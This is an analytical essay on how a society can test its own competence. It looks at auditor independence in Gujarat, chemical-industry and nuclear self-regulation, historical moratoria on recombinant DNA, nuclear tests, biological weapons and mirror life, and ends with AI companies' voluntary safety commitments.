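Events can correct a group even when all its members agree. In December 2020 the seventeen policymakers at the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, forecast inflation for 2021. Their median forecast was 1.8 per cent and the highest was 2.3 per cent. Inflation was more than 5 per cent. Comparing their forecasts would not have revealed the error, but rising prices did, and the bank raised interest rates sharply from March 2022. By the end of 2023 inflation was below 3 per cent.

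One bad forecast during a pandemic does not show that the policymakers are generally incompetent. A fair test needs a long record, like those used for recalibration. *Toward a theory of Evaluability* (2026) gives how many fresh questions with known answers are enough to measure accuracy. The number grows in proportion to ln(1/δ)/α², where α is the margin of error and δ is the chance that the estimate is off by more than α. By a standard statistical bound, 185 questions are enough to estimate someone's accuracy to within ten percentage points with 95 per cent confidence, and 738 are enough for five points.

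A society can collect enough cases to test its judgment about inflation or the weather, but not about rare disasters. To be 95 per cent confident that a technology causes disaster in fewer than one use in a thousand, it would need about 3,000 uses without a disaster. If a single disaster would end the society, it could measure the risk this way only by exposing itself to it. Even if the true rate were one in a thousand, the society would have about a 95 per cent chance of destroying itself before it completed the 3,000 uses.

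A society's survival is also hard to interpret as evidence of its competence, because any civilisation that looks back on its history will find that it has never destroyed itself, however reckless it has been. Philosophers disagree about how much this weakens the evidence. Long survival may still be some evidence of competence, since reckless civilisations are less likely to last long enough to look back. But nobody can compare the survivors with the civilisations that failed.

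### Near misses and small trials

Near misses can partly make up for a lack of disasters to learn from. Suppose a disaster happens only if three safeguards fail at once, and each fails independently in one use in ten. Disasters then occur in one use in a thousand, so a society might see none in 300 uses. But it would see each safeguard fail about 30 times, and could multiply the three failure rates to estimate the danger. It would also see each pair of safeguards fail together about three times. If pairs failed together much more often than that, the safeguards probably shared a weakness, and the true risk would be higher than this estimate.

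On 9 November 1979, screens at the American air defence headquarters showed a massive Soviet missile attack because someone had fed a training scenario into the live warning system. Officers checked the satellites and radars, which showed no missiles. The Americans learned, without fighting a war, that their computers could show an attack that wasn't happening.

People can draw the wrong lesson from a near miss. Hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets on flights before Challenger broke up in 1986, killing its crew of seven. In one case the gas had eroded a seal by a third of its radius, and NASA officials described this as a safety factor of three. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the accident, objected that the designers had not expected any erosion. The officials had evidence of a problem but discounted it because those flights had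 landed safely.

Small trials are another substitute, but they have to be slow enough for people to learn from one step before taking the next. In 2006 doctors in London tested a new antibody drug, TGN1412, on six volunteers, using one five-hundredth of the dose that had seemed safe in animals. They dosed the volunteers about ten minutes apart, so all six had received the drug before the first became seriously ill. All six suffered organ failure but survived. Waiting a day after the first dose would probably have spared the other five.

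Some dangers do not appear on a small scale. In 1930 the chemist Thomas Midgley breathed in one of the new chlorofluorocarbon gases, used in refrigerators, and blew out a candle with it to show that it was neither poisonous nor flammable. He was right on both points. But no test in a lecture hall could have revealed that the gases would destroy the ozone layer once industry had released them in huge quantities for decades.

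Even the smallest complete trial of mirror bacteria might be too large to be safe, because a single escaped cell could multiply. Biologists can safely test some parts, for example by exposing immune cells to mirror proteins, which cannot reproduce. If the immune cells ignored the proteins, that would be a strong reason not to make the bacterium. If they attacked the proteins, biologists still wouldn't know whether immune cells could stop a dividing bacterium.

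## Whether outside auditors do better than self-regulation

A test on mirror proteins is useful only if the scientists who run it report what they find, and a laboratory that hopes to continue the work has a reason to report good news. Organisations often address this problem by bringing in outside auditors. Auditors still belong to their civilisation, so they can't judge the whole of it from outside, but they might stop organisations within it from deceiving everyone else. Economists have measured how well this works at factories in the western Indian state of Gujarat.

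### Auditors whom the factories hired

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court required heavily polluting plants to send the state's Pollution Control Board an audit every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the board could disqualify any auditor who filed a false report. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant. Most of the plants made textiles, so some auditors were presumably inventing their readings.

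Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year trial with the board on 473 plants and used a lottery to put about half of them under new rules (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

| | Ordinary plants | Plants under the new rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, about 24,000 rupees | A central fund, 45,000 rupees |
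| Who checked the readings | Hardly anyone | Engineering colleges, which measured a random 20 per cent again without warning |
| Reward for accuracy | None | From the second year, between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

The colleges also took readings at some of the ordinary plants, without telling the auditors. The legal limit for soot and dust from a boiler chimney was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors reported that 93 per cent of the ordinary plants met it, and that 73 per cent had readings between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, where a plant would pass without arousing suspicion. The colleges found that 59 per cent were over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors at ordinary plants falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as legal, and the new rules cut this figure by about 80 per cent.

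Several audit firms worked under the old and new rules at the same time, and the same firm was more likely to report a violation at a plant the researchers had assigned to it than at one that had hired it. The new rules therefore did not work by attracting more honest people. An auditor whom the plant could replace was not really independent of it, because his next job depended on the people he was judging.

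About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* gives as a 28 per cent fall. Most of the fall was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, while the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This is probably because the board kept its harshest penalties mostly for the worst violations. It threatened to close a plant or cut off its power more than 70 per cent of the time when the plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but less than 10 per cent of the time when the plant was less than 50 per cent over. Honest reports seem to have changed a plant's behaviour only where it expected a heavy penalty.

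The trial cannot show which rule mattered most, because the plants received them all together. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests the bonuses helped, but they began everywhere at the same time. A few extremely dirty ordinary plants account for part of the difference in pollution, which shrinks to about 0.11 standard deviations when Duflo and colleagues cap the highest 1 per cent of readings. They also warn that over a longer period the colleges might begin to collude with the auditors.

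Manufacturers had complained that the audits were useless because the board never acted on the reports (Harvard Kennedy School, 2016). In 2010 the High Court kept the audits and ordered the board to act on them. Since 2015 the board's software has assigned auditors at random across the state, so neither plants nor officials can choose them.

### A chemical industry that graded itself

In December 1984 a gas leak from a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. The whole chemical industry's reputation suffered, and by 1990 only 14 per cent of Americans had a favourable opinion of it, down from 30 per cent a decade earlier. In 1989 the main American trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care, which every member had to join. Its codes contain more than 100 management practices. They require a company to keep reducing its waste, for example, but let it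 decide by how much.

Companies assessed their own progress and reported it to the association. When King and Lenox examined the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* in 2000, the association had never expelled a company for falling short. One of its board members called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". King and Lenox followed 3,606 facilities from 1987 to 1996, weighting each chemical released by its toxicity. Companies that joined polluted more than others of similar size in the same lines of business, and after joining they improved more slowly than non-members.

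That second result was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox used a method that allows for lasting differences between companies. The facilities also reported their own releases, so members may have looked dirtier partly because they reported more carefully. The safer conclusion is that membership did not help. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, and without a comparison to non-members, members could easily have mistaken this for the programme's success.

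Companies chose whether to join the programme, so a difference between members and non-members might reflect which companies joined. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this in a study of 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. They found that joining increased a plant's pollution relative to comparable plants outside the programme. However, Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, report that another study by the same two economists found fewer accidents among members. Both results would make sense if companies mainly regulate what hurts them, since an explosion destroys a company's own equipment, while much of the harm from its waste falls on other people.

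Outsiders found it hard to check what members were doing. In 1992 a campaign group telephoned 192 member facilities and asked nine questions about their policies, which the programme required them to make public. Only 58 per cent responded, and only 17 per cent of those answered every question. The association introduced reviews by other companies in 1996, but the reviewers did not look for breaches of regulations. When the campaigners repeated their calls in 1998, only a quarter of the facilities could or would give the information.

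From 2005 the association required every member to obtain a certificate from an independent body and renew it every three years. Many critics had wanted this remedy, but it seems to have made little difference. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) studied 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. An earlier draft reported a reduction, so the answer may depend on the statistical method. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) also found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities. These results do not rule out a small benefit.

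One likely reason is that the certifiers assessed management practices, and a plant can follow every required procedure without reducing its emissions. Another likely reason is money. In every market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly. If this was also true of the chemical certifiers, they had the same reason to be lenient as the auditors in Gujarat.

### Nuclear operators who inspected one another

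On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. That December the companies that ran America's nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect every plant. Its teams spend about two weeks at a plant and include experienced staff from other companies, who know which shortcuts to look for. INPO grades each plant and discusses the grades at a private meeting of the companies' chief executives, so the head of a badly run plant has to face peers who know about it.

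Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes the early history of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The title refers to the operators' belief that another serious accident at any plant could close all the others. Federal law also makes every operator contribute if an accident at one reactor causes more damage than its own insurance covers. Operators therefore wanted inspectors to find faults at each other's plants. INPO's inspectors come from inside the industry, but they had a stronger motive to report a bad plant than an outside auditor hired by that plant.

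Rees judged INPO a considerable success. In the decade after it was founded, emergency shutdowns became much rarer and plants ran more reliably. It is hard to tell how much of this was due to INPO, because every American nuclear operator joined, leaving no non-members for comparison, and the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island.

The best-known case in the book suggests that peer pressure depended heavily on the regulator. INPO criticised the managers of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but they changed very little. In March 1987 the commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty, which stopped the plant from earning money. The following January INPO sent the company a scathing assessment of its management, and the company's two most senior executives soon left.

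King and Lenox, drawing on Rees, describe the commission as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". They add that INPO had fewer members than Responsible Care, and that government regulation limited competition between its members, so a company lost little by helping another to improve. The industry's mutual insurer adds some pressure by considering INPO's grades when it sets premiums. But the operators own the insurer, and higher premiums are a much weaker threat than losing the right to run a reactor. King later argued more generally, in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that effective programmes discipline their members through campaigning organisations or the threat of government regulation.

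Peer inspectors can also overlook the same problems as the plant and the regulator. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a steel lining about a centimetre thick was holding back the high-pressure water. INPO and the commission had both inspected the plant while the hole was growing without finding it.

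### What makes an auditor independent

An auditor's independence depends on what he stands to lose by reporting the truth. Auditors in Gujarat became more honest when plants could no longer choose, pay or dismiss them, and when someone measured the same chimneys again to check their readings. Each of these protections would be weak alone. An auditor paid from a central fund would still profit from a reputation for leniency if plants could choose him, and an assigned auditor could still take a bribe if nobody checked his work.

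An outside auditor also needs access and knowledge. King and Lenox call for "informed outsiders", but the campaigners who telephoned the chemical plants were uninformed outsiders. INPO's inspectors are well informed, partly because INPO keeps its reports confidential, so managers can speak frankly. But that confidentiality also prevents the public from checking whether INPO is too lenient. The evaluators whom AI companies have begun to admit will face the same choice between access and openness.

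Even a truthful and well-informed auditor may be no better than the people he audits at noticing a mistake that everyone makes. In the Gujarat trial, colleges checked the auditors' readings using the same equipment and procedures, and an auditor's bonus depended on how closely his readings matched theirs. If all the instruments had read too low, an auditor who recorded the wrong figure would have earned the full bonus.

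### From factories to a civilisation

All three cases took place inside a state. A court created the audits in Gujarat and made the regulator use them, and the regulator could cut off a plant's electricity. The American government could close a reactor. Nobody has this kind of power over a civilisation, and if a higher inspector were added, someone would have to inspect him too.

Some of the Gujarat reforms do not need a higher authority, though. Governments worried about mirror life could agree to choose inspectors by lot, pay them from a common fund, and have a team from a rival country repeat some of the inspections. Each government would have a motive to catch the others, as the nuclear operators did. The Australian Institute of Criminology's *Policing pollution*, a study of Responsible Care, suggests that voluntary compliance by most firms may depend on coercing a minority of free riders.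 A large majority of states could perhaps coerce a small country, but it is much less clear that they could coerce the most powerful one.

These findings are therefore mainly evidence about whether the parts of a civilisation can keep one another honest, and much weaker evidence about whether the whole can discover that it is incompetent. A factory manager in Gujarat could measure his own emissions whenever he liked, and the audit existed to inform the regulator. When a civilisation misjudges its own competence, there may be nobody inside it who knows the truth.

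## What happened to earlier self-imposed limits on dangerous technology

Scientists and governments have sometimes given up a dangerous technology when no higher authority could force them to. Biologists once kept a moratorium for seven months, but a government that had helped to sponsor a treaty broke it from the start.

| Limit | Who raised the danger | Who set the limit | Who judged compliance | What a violator could lose | How long it held |
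|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Biologists in the field | The same biologists, then their main funder | Colleagues, then university committees | Reputation, then federal grants | Seven months, followed by rules that the funder gradually relaxed |
| Nuclear tests, 1958 | Scientists and non-nuclear governments | The three nuclear powers | Each power, watching the others | The others' restraint | 34 months |
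| Biological weapons, 1969 and 1972 | Scientists and officials | President Nixon, then a treaty | No inspectors | Very little | In the United States, apparently until now; in the Soviet Union, never |
| Mirror life, 2024 | Biologists, some of whom had worked towards it | The same biologists, then some funders | Researchers, their institutions and a federal panel | Reputation and federal grants | Two years so far, though nobody can make it yet |

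### Biologists who stopped their own experiments

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in rodents. Robert Pollack, who studied such viruses at another laboratory, telephoned Berg to object that the altered bacteria might escape and infect people. Berg could not show that this was impossible, so he postponed the experiment. Two years later other biologists found a simple way to join DNA from different species and copy it in bacteria. With this technique, known as recombinant DNA, many laboratories would soon be able to do experiments like the one Berg had postponed.

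In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone experiments that gave bacteria new toxins, new resistance to antibiotics, or genes from animal viruses. The letter had no legal force, but as far as anyone knows every laboratory complied. Many biologists badly wanted to do these experiments and some were racing one another, so their compliance is good evidence that a profession can restrain itself for a short time. It probably helped that the field was small and that a biologist gained little from an experiment he could not publish.

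In February 1975, about 140 scientists met at Asilomar and replaced the moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments with safety rules based on each experiment's estimated risk. Riskier experiments would need better-sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and the rules still barred a few of the most dangerous experiments. On the last evening, lawyers warned the scientists that anyone injured by their work could sue them. The next morning, nearly all the scientists voted for the rules.

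The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued its own guidelines for recombinant DNA research in June 1976. Universities had to set up committees to check experiments, and a laboratory that broke the rules could lose its grants. In 1980 Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, used recombinant DNA to treat two patients abroad without his university's approval, and the NIH withdrew some of his funding. By then it had begun to relax the guidelines, because tests suggested that weakened laboratory bacteria did not survive well in people and nobody was known to have fallen ill. Biologists could learn that they had been too cautious because they could test the risks in sealed rooms.

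Critics of Asilomar objected more to who had made the rules and what the rules left out than to the rules themselves. The organisers had decided beforehand not to discuss biological weapons or the alteration of human genes. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists alone had decided to impose the moratorium and to lift it. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff said Asilomar was the first time in history that "the incendiaries formed their own fire brigade". Sheila Jasanoff and two colleagues argued in *CRISPR Democracy* (2015) that the scientists had reduced a broad public question to one about laboratory hazards, which only they were qualified to answer.

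Excluding laypeople probably did not distort the verdict on safety very much. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT and asked a board of residents, none of whom worked in the field, to review them. After months of hearings, the residents recommended letting the work go ahead under slightly stricter rules than the NIH's. But excluding laypeople did allow the organisers to set aside the other questions, and in 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had altered the genes of twin girls before birth.

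### A test ban that nobody could check

In 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, whose yield its scientists had badly underestimated. Fallout landed on Marshall Islanders and on the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. Governments without nuclear weapons began to call for an end to testing. In January 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition signed by more than 9,000 scientists.

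The Soviet Union announced a halt that March, just after finishing a series of tests. In August the United States and Britain offered to stop for a year from 31 October, when talks on a treaty would begin in Geneva. The Soviet Union resumed testing, and all three countries hurried to test before that date. The Americans exploded 37 devices in seven weeks. The last Soviet test came on 3 November, after which all three countries stopped.

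The countries had not agreed on inspectors or on a definition of a test. Each watched the others with seismographs and air samples, which would reveal an explosion in the open air but might miss a small one underground. In 1959, American physicists calculated that a bomb in a large enough cavern would shake the ground much less, which made hidden tests seem harder to detect. The United States also judged its own conduct generously. Los Alamos scientists secretly carried out a few dozen experiments that each released less nuclear energy than a pound of high explosive, and officials decided that these did not count as weapons tests.

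The American pledge ran out at the end of 1959. President Eisenhower said that the United States was now free to test but would give notice first. France, which had made no pledge, exploded its first bomb in the Sahara in February 1960. On 30 August 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet government announced that it would resume testing, and it exploded a bomb two days later. It tested more than fifty in about two months, including the largest in history. It must have been preparing these tests while it was still negotiating in Geneva. The Americans resumed testing underground two weeks after the first Soviet test.

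Better detection would not have saved the moratorium, because the Soviet Union left openly. By leaving, it lost only its rivals' restraint, and its leaders evidently valued new weapons more. But the lack of inspection had delayed the treaty that might have given it more to lose by leaving. In early 1963 the Americans wanted at least seven inspections a year of suspicious tremors, and the Soviet Union would allow no more than three.

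In August 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each could detect the others' explosions without entering their territory. They left out underground tests, which were harder to detect from abroad, although many people wanted a complete ban. None of the three has tested a weapon in any of the banned places since. Fallout fell sharply, but the Americans and Soviets carried out about twice as many tests after the treaty as before it, all of them underground.

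France and China did not sign the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. France tested nuclear weapons in the atmosphere until 1974, and China until 1980. Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice, but France refused to take part. In 1974 its leaders announced that the current series of atmospheric tests would be the last. The court then ruled that these statements legally bound France, although it had made them of its own accord and received nothing in return. Hobbes would have said that France was not bound, because it had bound only itself. The court had no means of enforcing its ruling, but France kept its word.

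### A renunciation and a secret programme

The United States had been developing biological weapons since the Second World War. When the Nixon administration reviewed them in 1969, scientists such as the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson argued that they were unreliable in war and that American research might show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. In November President Nixon gave them up and ordered the army to destroy its stocks. He had considered the danger, but he also thought the country didn't need them. He told his speechwriter William Safire that the United States would respond to a germ attack with nuclear weapons.

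A Senate committee found in 1975 that the Central Intelligence Agency had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin, enough to kill thousands of people, despite the president's order. Madison's arrangement worked as he intended, since one branch had investigated another and published what it found.

In 1972 the Soviet Union joined the United States and Britain in sponsoring the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans making or keeping biological agents in types and quantities that have no peaceful or protective purpose. The same stock of anthrax may therefore be legal or illegal depending on its intended use. The convention has no inspectors. A government that suspects another of violating it can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

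Soviet leaders expanded their biological weapons programme soon after signing the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. They hid much of it inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian vaccine maker that came to employ tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected a leak, but several Western scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found the Soviet explanation plausible. Meselson changed his mind after he led a team to the city in the early 1990s and found that the victims had lived or worked in a narrow band downwind of the plant.

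The treaty did little to expose any of this. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme, and President Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, recalled in *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's announcement and had assumed the Americans were hiding their weapons better. The Americans had in fact stopped, but they had given the Soviets no way to verify it.

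Negotiators spent the 1990s drafting a system of inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose commercial and military secrets. Detecting a biological weapons programme is harder than detecting an atmospheric nuclear test, because the same fermenters can make vaccines and weapons. An inspector might need to know as much as the people he inspected and still be unable to prove what they intended.

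### Mirror life after the warning

Biologists noticed the danger of recombinant DNA before anyone had done the worst experiments, and they have done so again with mirror life. Kate Adamala and John Glass, who signed the December 2024 warning about mirror life, had begun working towards a mirror cell in about 2018. They describe themselves as passionate defenders of free research who seldom call for bans in *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, published in *The Scientist*. According to *Biological risk from the mirror world*, most scientists who had thought about mirror life had assumed that it would hardly interact with ordinary life and so would be harmless.

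Not every expert fully accepts the new view. Dr Perrin, an immunologist, told the American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) that the warning should have discussed in more depth how the immune system might respond to mirror bacteria and how many drugs might work against them. Ruslan Medzhitov, an immunologist who co-wrote the warning, replied in effect that a mistake could devastate the world, so everyone had to agree on how to proceed.

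Funders acted before governments did. The European Union, the United States and China had all paid for mirror-life projects, some as recently as 2019 (BBC Science Focus). After the warning, several American funders confirmed that they would not support work aimed at creating mirror life (The Biologist). The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American policy institute, hoped these promises and an international code of conduct would prepare the way for stronger government action.

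The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* of 20 July 2026 bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a biological agent more harmful in any of seven ways. A footnote adds the creation of mirror organisms to the list.

Under the policy, a scientist who wants a federal grant must first state in writing whether the work falls under the ban, and the university must certify the answer. A new federal review body examines doubtful projects and may audit up to a quarter of the projects whose scientists answered no. Scientists who fail to report that their work has come under the ban can lose their grants and be barred from new ones for up to five years. As with the factories in Gujarat, the first report comes from someone with an interest in the result, but the audits are random and the government pays for them.

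The ban covers only federal money. Universities that receive federal money must report privately funded work of the same kind, but the US government concedes that stopping all of it would need new laws. Designing an organism purely on a computer remains legal. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reported the American Society for Microbiology's objection that some of the banned categories include research needed against infectious diseases. The society's complaint was about the policy in general, not about mirror life.

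Mirror life is subject to recommendations but no binding global ban, and scientists disagree about where a ban should begin. Mirror molecules have uses of their own. Etelcalcetide, a drug for dialysis patients, consists almost entirely of right-handed amino acids. The Straits Times article, by the hosts of a September 2026 conference in Singapore, proposes closer scrutiny as research approaches an organism that can reproduce, rather than a single red line. The article mentions a synthetic cell, made of ordinary molecules, that University of Minnesota researchers reported in 2026. The cell could copy its genome and divide for a few generations. Such work does not aim to create mirror life, but its methods might one day help someone do so.

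The choice of who discusses these limits resembles the one made for the first Asilomar meeting. The people who issued the warning organise meetings through the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which asked the American National Academies to hold a workshop on the science and how to govern it. Critics may again say that the scientists framed the question, but self-interest is a less likely explanation this time because the scientists are arguing against their own projects.

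In Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ*, a columnist asks why AI companies have not followed the scientists who halted work on mirror life, and lists five conditions that made that halt possible. Scientists agreed that the harm could not be contained, the pioneers were willing to abandon their work, the field was small, no company had invested in it, and no state had staked its position on winning. The last two conditions may soon change. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, which RAND published in November 2026, estimates that the first mirror organism is perhaps ten to thirty years away, whereas the experiments that biologists gave up in 1974 could have been done that week.

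### How often people have held back

Four cases are too few to show how common restraint is. Matthijs Maas, who studies the governance of technology, argues in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that people have delayed or abandoned promising technologies surprisingly often. American, British and Soviet officials dropped plans for radiological weapons that would have spread "death dust". The physicist Edward Teller proposed a bomb some 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody built it. States abandoned most of the roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they began or considered. Maas has since described a list of about 160 candidate cases, many of which still need investigation.

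The nuclear programmes are the most useful of these examples, because we can count both the states that stopped and the states that went on. But some states stopped largely because of an outside authority, rather than by limiting themselves. South Korea and Taiwan gave up their efforts largely because the United States, which protected them, insisted on it.

Other examples are doubtful because the technology may have simply lost to a better alternative. Maas includes Project West Ford, an American plan to help radio communication by putting half a billion copper needles into orbit. The air force launched the needles in 1963 and they worked, but communications satellites did the job better. He also attributes the decline of early electric cars partly to buyers who thought petrol cars more masculine, but petrol cars could also travel much further without stopping, which seems a sufficient reason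 to prefer them. Maas warns that the motives are hard to disentangle and that cost, political infighting and technical doubts explain many cases. He finds real concern about risk, treaties or public opinion in only a few.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, uses a narrower definition in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. It looks for cases in which someone could have expected to gain a great deal from a technology but held back because of the harm to other people. By 2023 the group had investigated three, which it lists in *Incentivized technologies not pursued* along with about a dozen others that it thinks plausible but has not checked.

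One of the three is geoengineering, here meaning cooling the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. The group estimates that this could be worth between one and ten trillion dollars a year, at about a thousandth of the cost. Another is nuclear power, which Italy banned and American regulators made much more expensive. The third is the human challenge trial, in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month, but researchers ran none until several vaccines had approval.

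These cases suggest that norms can be very strong. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* points out that regulators are blamed for approving something harmful but get little credit for approving something good, so they lean towards refusal. It also gives the main reason to doubt that these cases show restraint, which is that a technology may be worth a trillion dollars to the world but very little to anyone in a position to build it. Vaccine companies, for example, would not have earned much more by selling their vaccines a month earlier. If nobody had much to gain from building a technology, the fact that it wasn't built does not show that anyone held back.

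The cases also show that restraint can be unwise. Many people died of air pollution from coal plants that nuclear reactors could have replaced. Opponents of geoengineering say nobody has shown it to be safe, but they have also stopped small experiments that could help show whether it is. A limit that blocks the research needed to lift it may last long after the reasons for it have gone. The mirror-life appeal partly avoids this problem, because scientists can still study mirror proteins and other parts that cannot reproduce.

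### Restraint, or only a lack of interest

A government's stated reason for giving up a weapon is weak evidence of its real reason, and its behaviour is usually more informative. It may say the weapon was dangerous when it had really found it useless, or say the weapon was useless to avoid admitting moral doubts.

A considered limit should hold even when breaking it becomes cheaper. People who stop because a project is too expensive will start again once they can afford it, but those who stop because of the danger will stay stopped, or at least reassess the danger first. A second test is whether the people who stopped could have continued. Berg and his colleagues had the equipment, grants and motive to do so. The United States could make excellent biological weapons in 1969 but saw little use for them. No one can make a mirror bacterium yet, so the biologists who have renounced the work have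 given up a future project rather than a method that already works.

Comparing countries in similar positions can also help. If two countries could build a technology at the same cost, and only the one where people worried about the risk refrained, the worry probably made a difference. Nuclear power is a fairly convincing example, since France built dozens of reactors while neighbouring Italy voted to close its few. But the two countries also differed in other ways, including that French governments had wanted a nuclear industry for the sake of national independence.

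A limit may also begin for one reason and continue for another. Nixon gave up biological weapons partly because they seemed useless. If they became useful, an American government would still face a treaty, a domestic law that makes them a crime, and officials who have spent their careers treating them as abhorrent. Limits that require little sacrifice can therefore be worth having, because people can build laws and habits around them while nobody has much reason to object.

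Such habits can also be fragile. Climate scientists treated geoengineering as almost unmentionable for decades, until the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo in 2006. Within two years, the number of papers on the subject had grown more than twentyfold, according to AI Impacts. Most of this work was research rather than deployment, so the change may have been healthy. But it shows that a norm in a small field, such as mirror life research, can depend heavily on a few prestigious people.

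### Cases missing from the record

Any count of successes and failures also has to allow for unseen cases. Maas argues that failed restraint is easier to notice, because a weapon that was built leaves much more evidence than one that was abandoned. Suppose that people seriously considered 100 dangerous technologies, built 40 and dropped 60. If historians know about all 40 but only six of those dropped, restraint will appear to have succeeded in 13 per cent of cases (six out of 46) instead of 60 per cent.

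A researcher who looks only for cases of restraint cannot tell how often it succeeds, because he also needs to count the technologies that people went on to build. Some of the technologies he lists as successes may never have been seriously proposed. A fairer method would be to start from a list drawn up beforehand, such as the hundred likely innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published in 1967, and find out what happened to each. This would still miss whatever governments kept secret. Outsiders learned about most of the Soviet biological weapons programme only because people defected and the state collapsed.

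The human record contains only failures that people survived, because a society that destroyed itself by breaking a limit would have left nobody to record it. The powers that resumed nuclear testing in 1961 were able to sign a treaty two years later. The anthrax that escaped at Sverdlovsk does not normally spread from one person to another, but Soviet factories also produced smallpox, which does.

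The surviving record could mislead us about how dangerous past failures of restraint were. Suppose restraint has failed ten times. If each failure had a 1 per cent chance of being fatal to civilisation, the chance of surviving all ten is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 per cent. If each had a 10 per cent chance, it is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. Survivors in either case would see the same record of ten failures, none of them fatal.

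Even if survival counts as evidence, it favours the lower risk by a factor of only about 2.6 (0.90 divided by 0.35), too little to reassure anyone who already had good reason to think the risk was high. Maas briefly mentions philosophers' doubts about such evidence, usually called the "anthropic shadow".

Forgotten successes make restraint look rarer than it is, and missing catastrophes make its failures look less serious than they could be. These two gaps in the record do not cancel out. A society that corrected only for the forgotten successes would become more hopeful about restraint, but it might also conclude from its history that it can recover from failure, when with mirror life it might not get a second attempt.

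## Voluntary limits at AI companies from 2023 to December 2026

The biologists who renounced mirror life gave up something that nobody could yet make or sell. AI companies already sell the technology they say may become dangerous, and they are competing to improve it. Governments could regulate these companies closely but have mostly left them to limit themselves. The companies' record since 2023 therefore shows how an industry behaves when an outside authority exists but seldom acts.

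### Promises that companies marked themselves

In July 2023 seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more companies joined later. They promised, for example, to test new models for dangerous abilities before releasing them and to protect their models' weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model. The White House set no penalty for breaking a commitment.

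Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) scored the 16 signatories in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, using only what each company had made public. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights was 17 per cent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. These scores measure disclosure as much as conduct, since a company may guard its weights well without saying how. Outsiders therefore could not tell which of the silent companies were keeping their promise.

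In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies from several countries promised to publish thresholds beyond which they would consider a model's risks intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. About a dozen companies had published such policies by early 2025. However, each company set its own thresholds and would decide for itself whether a model had crossed them.

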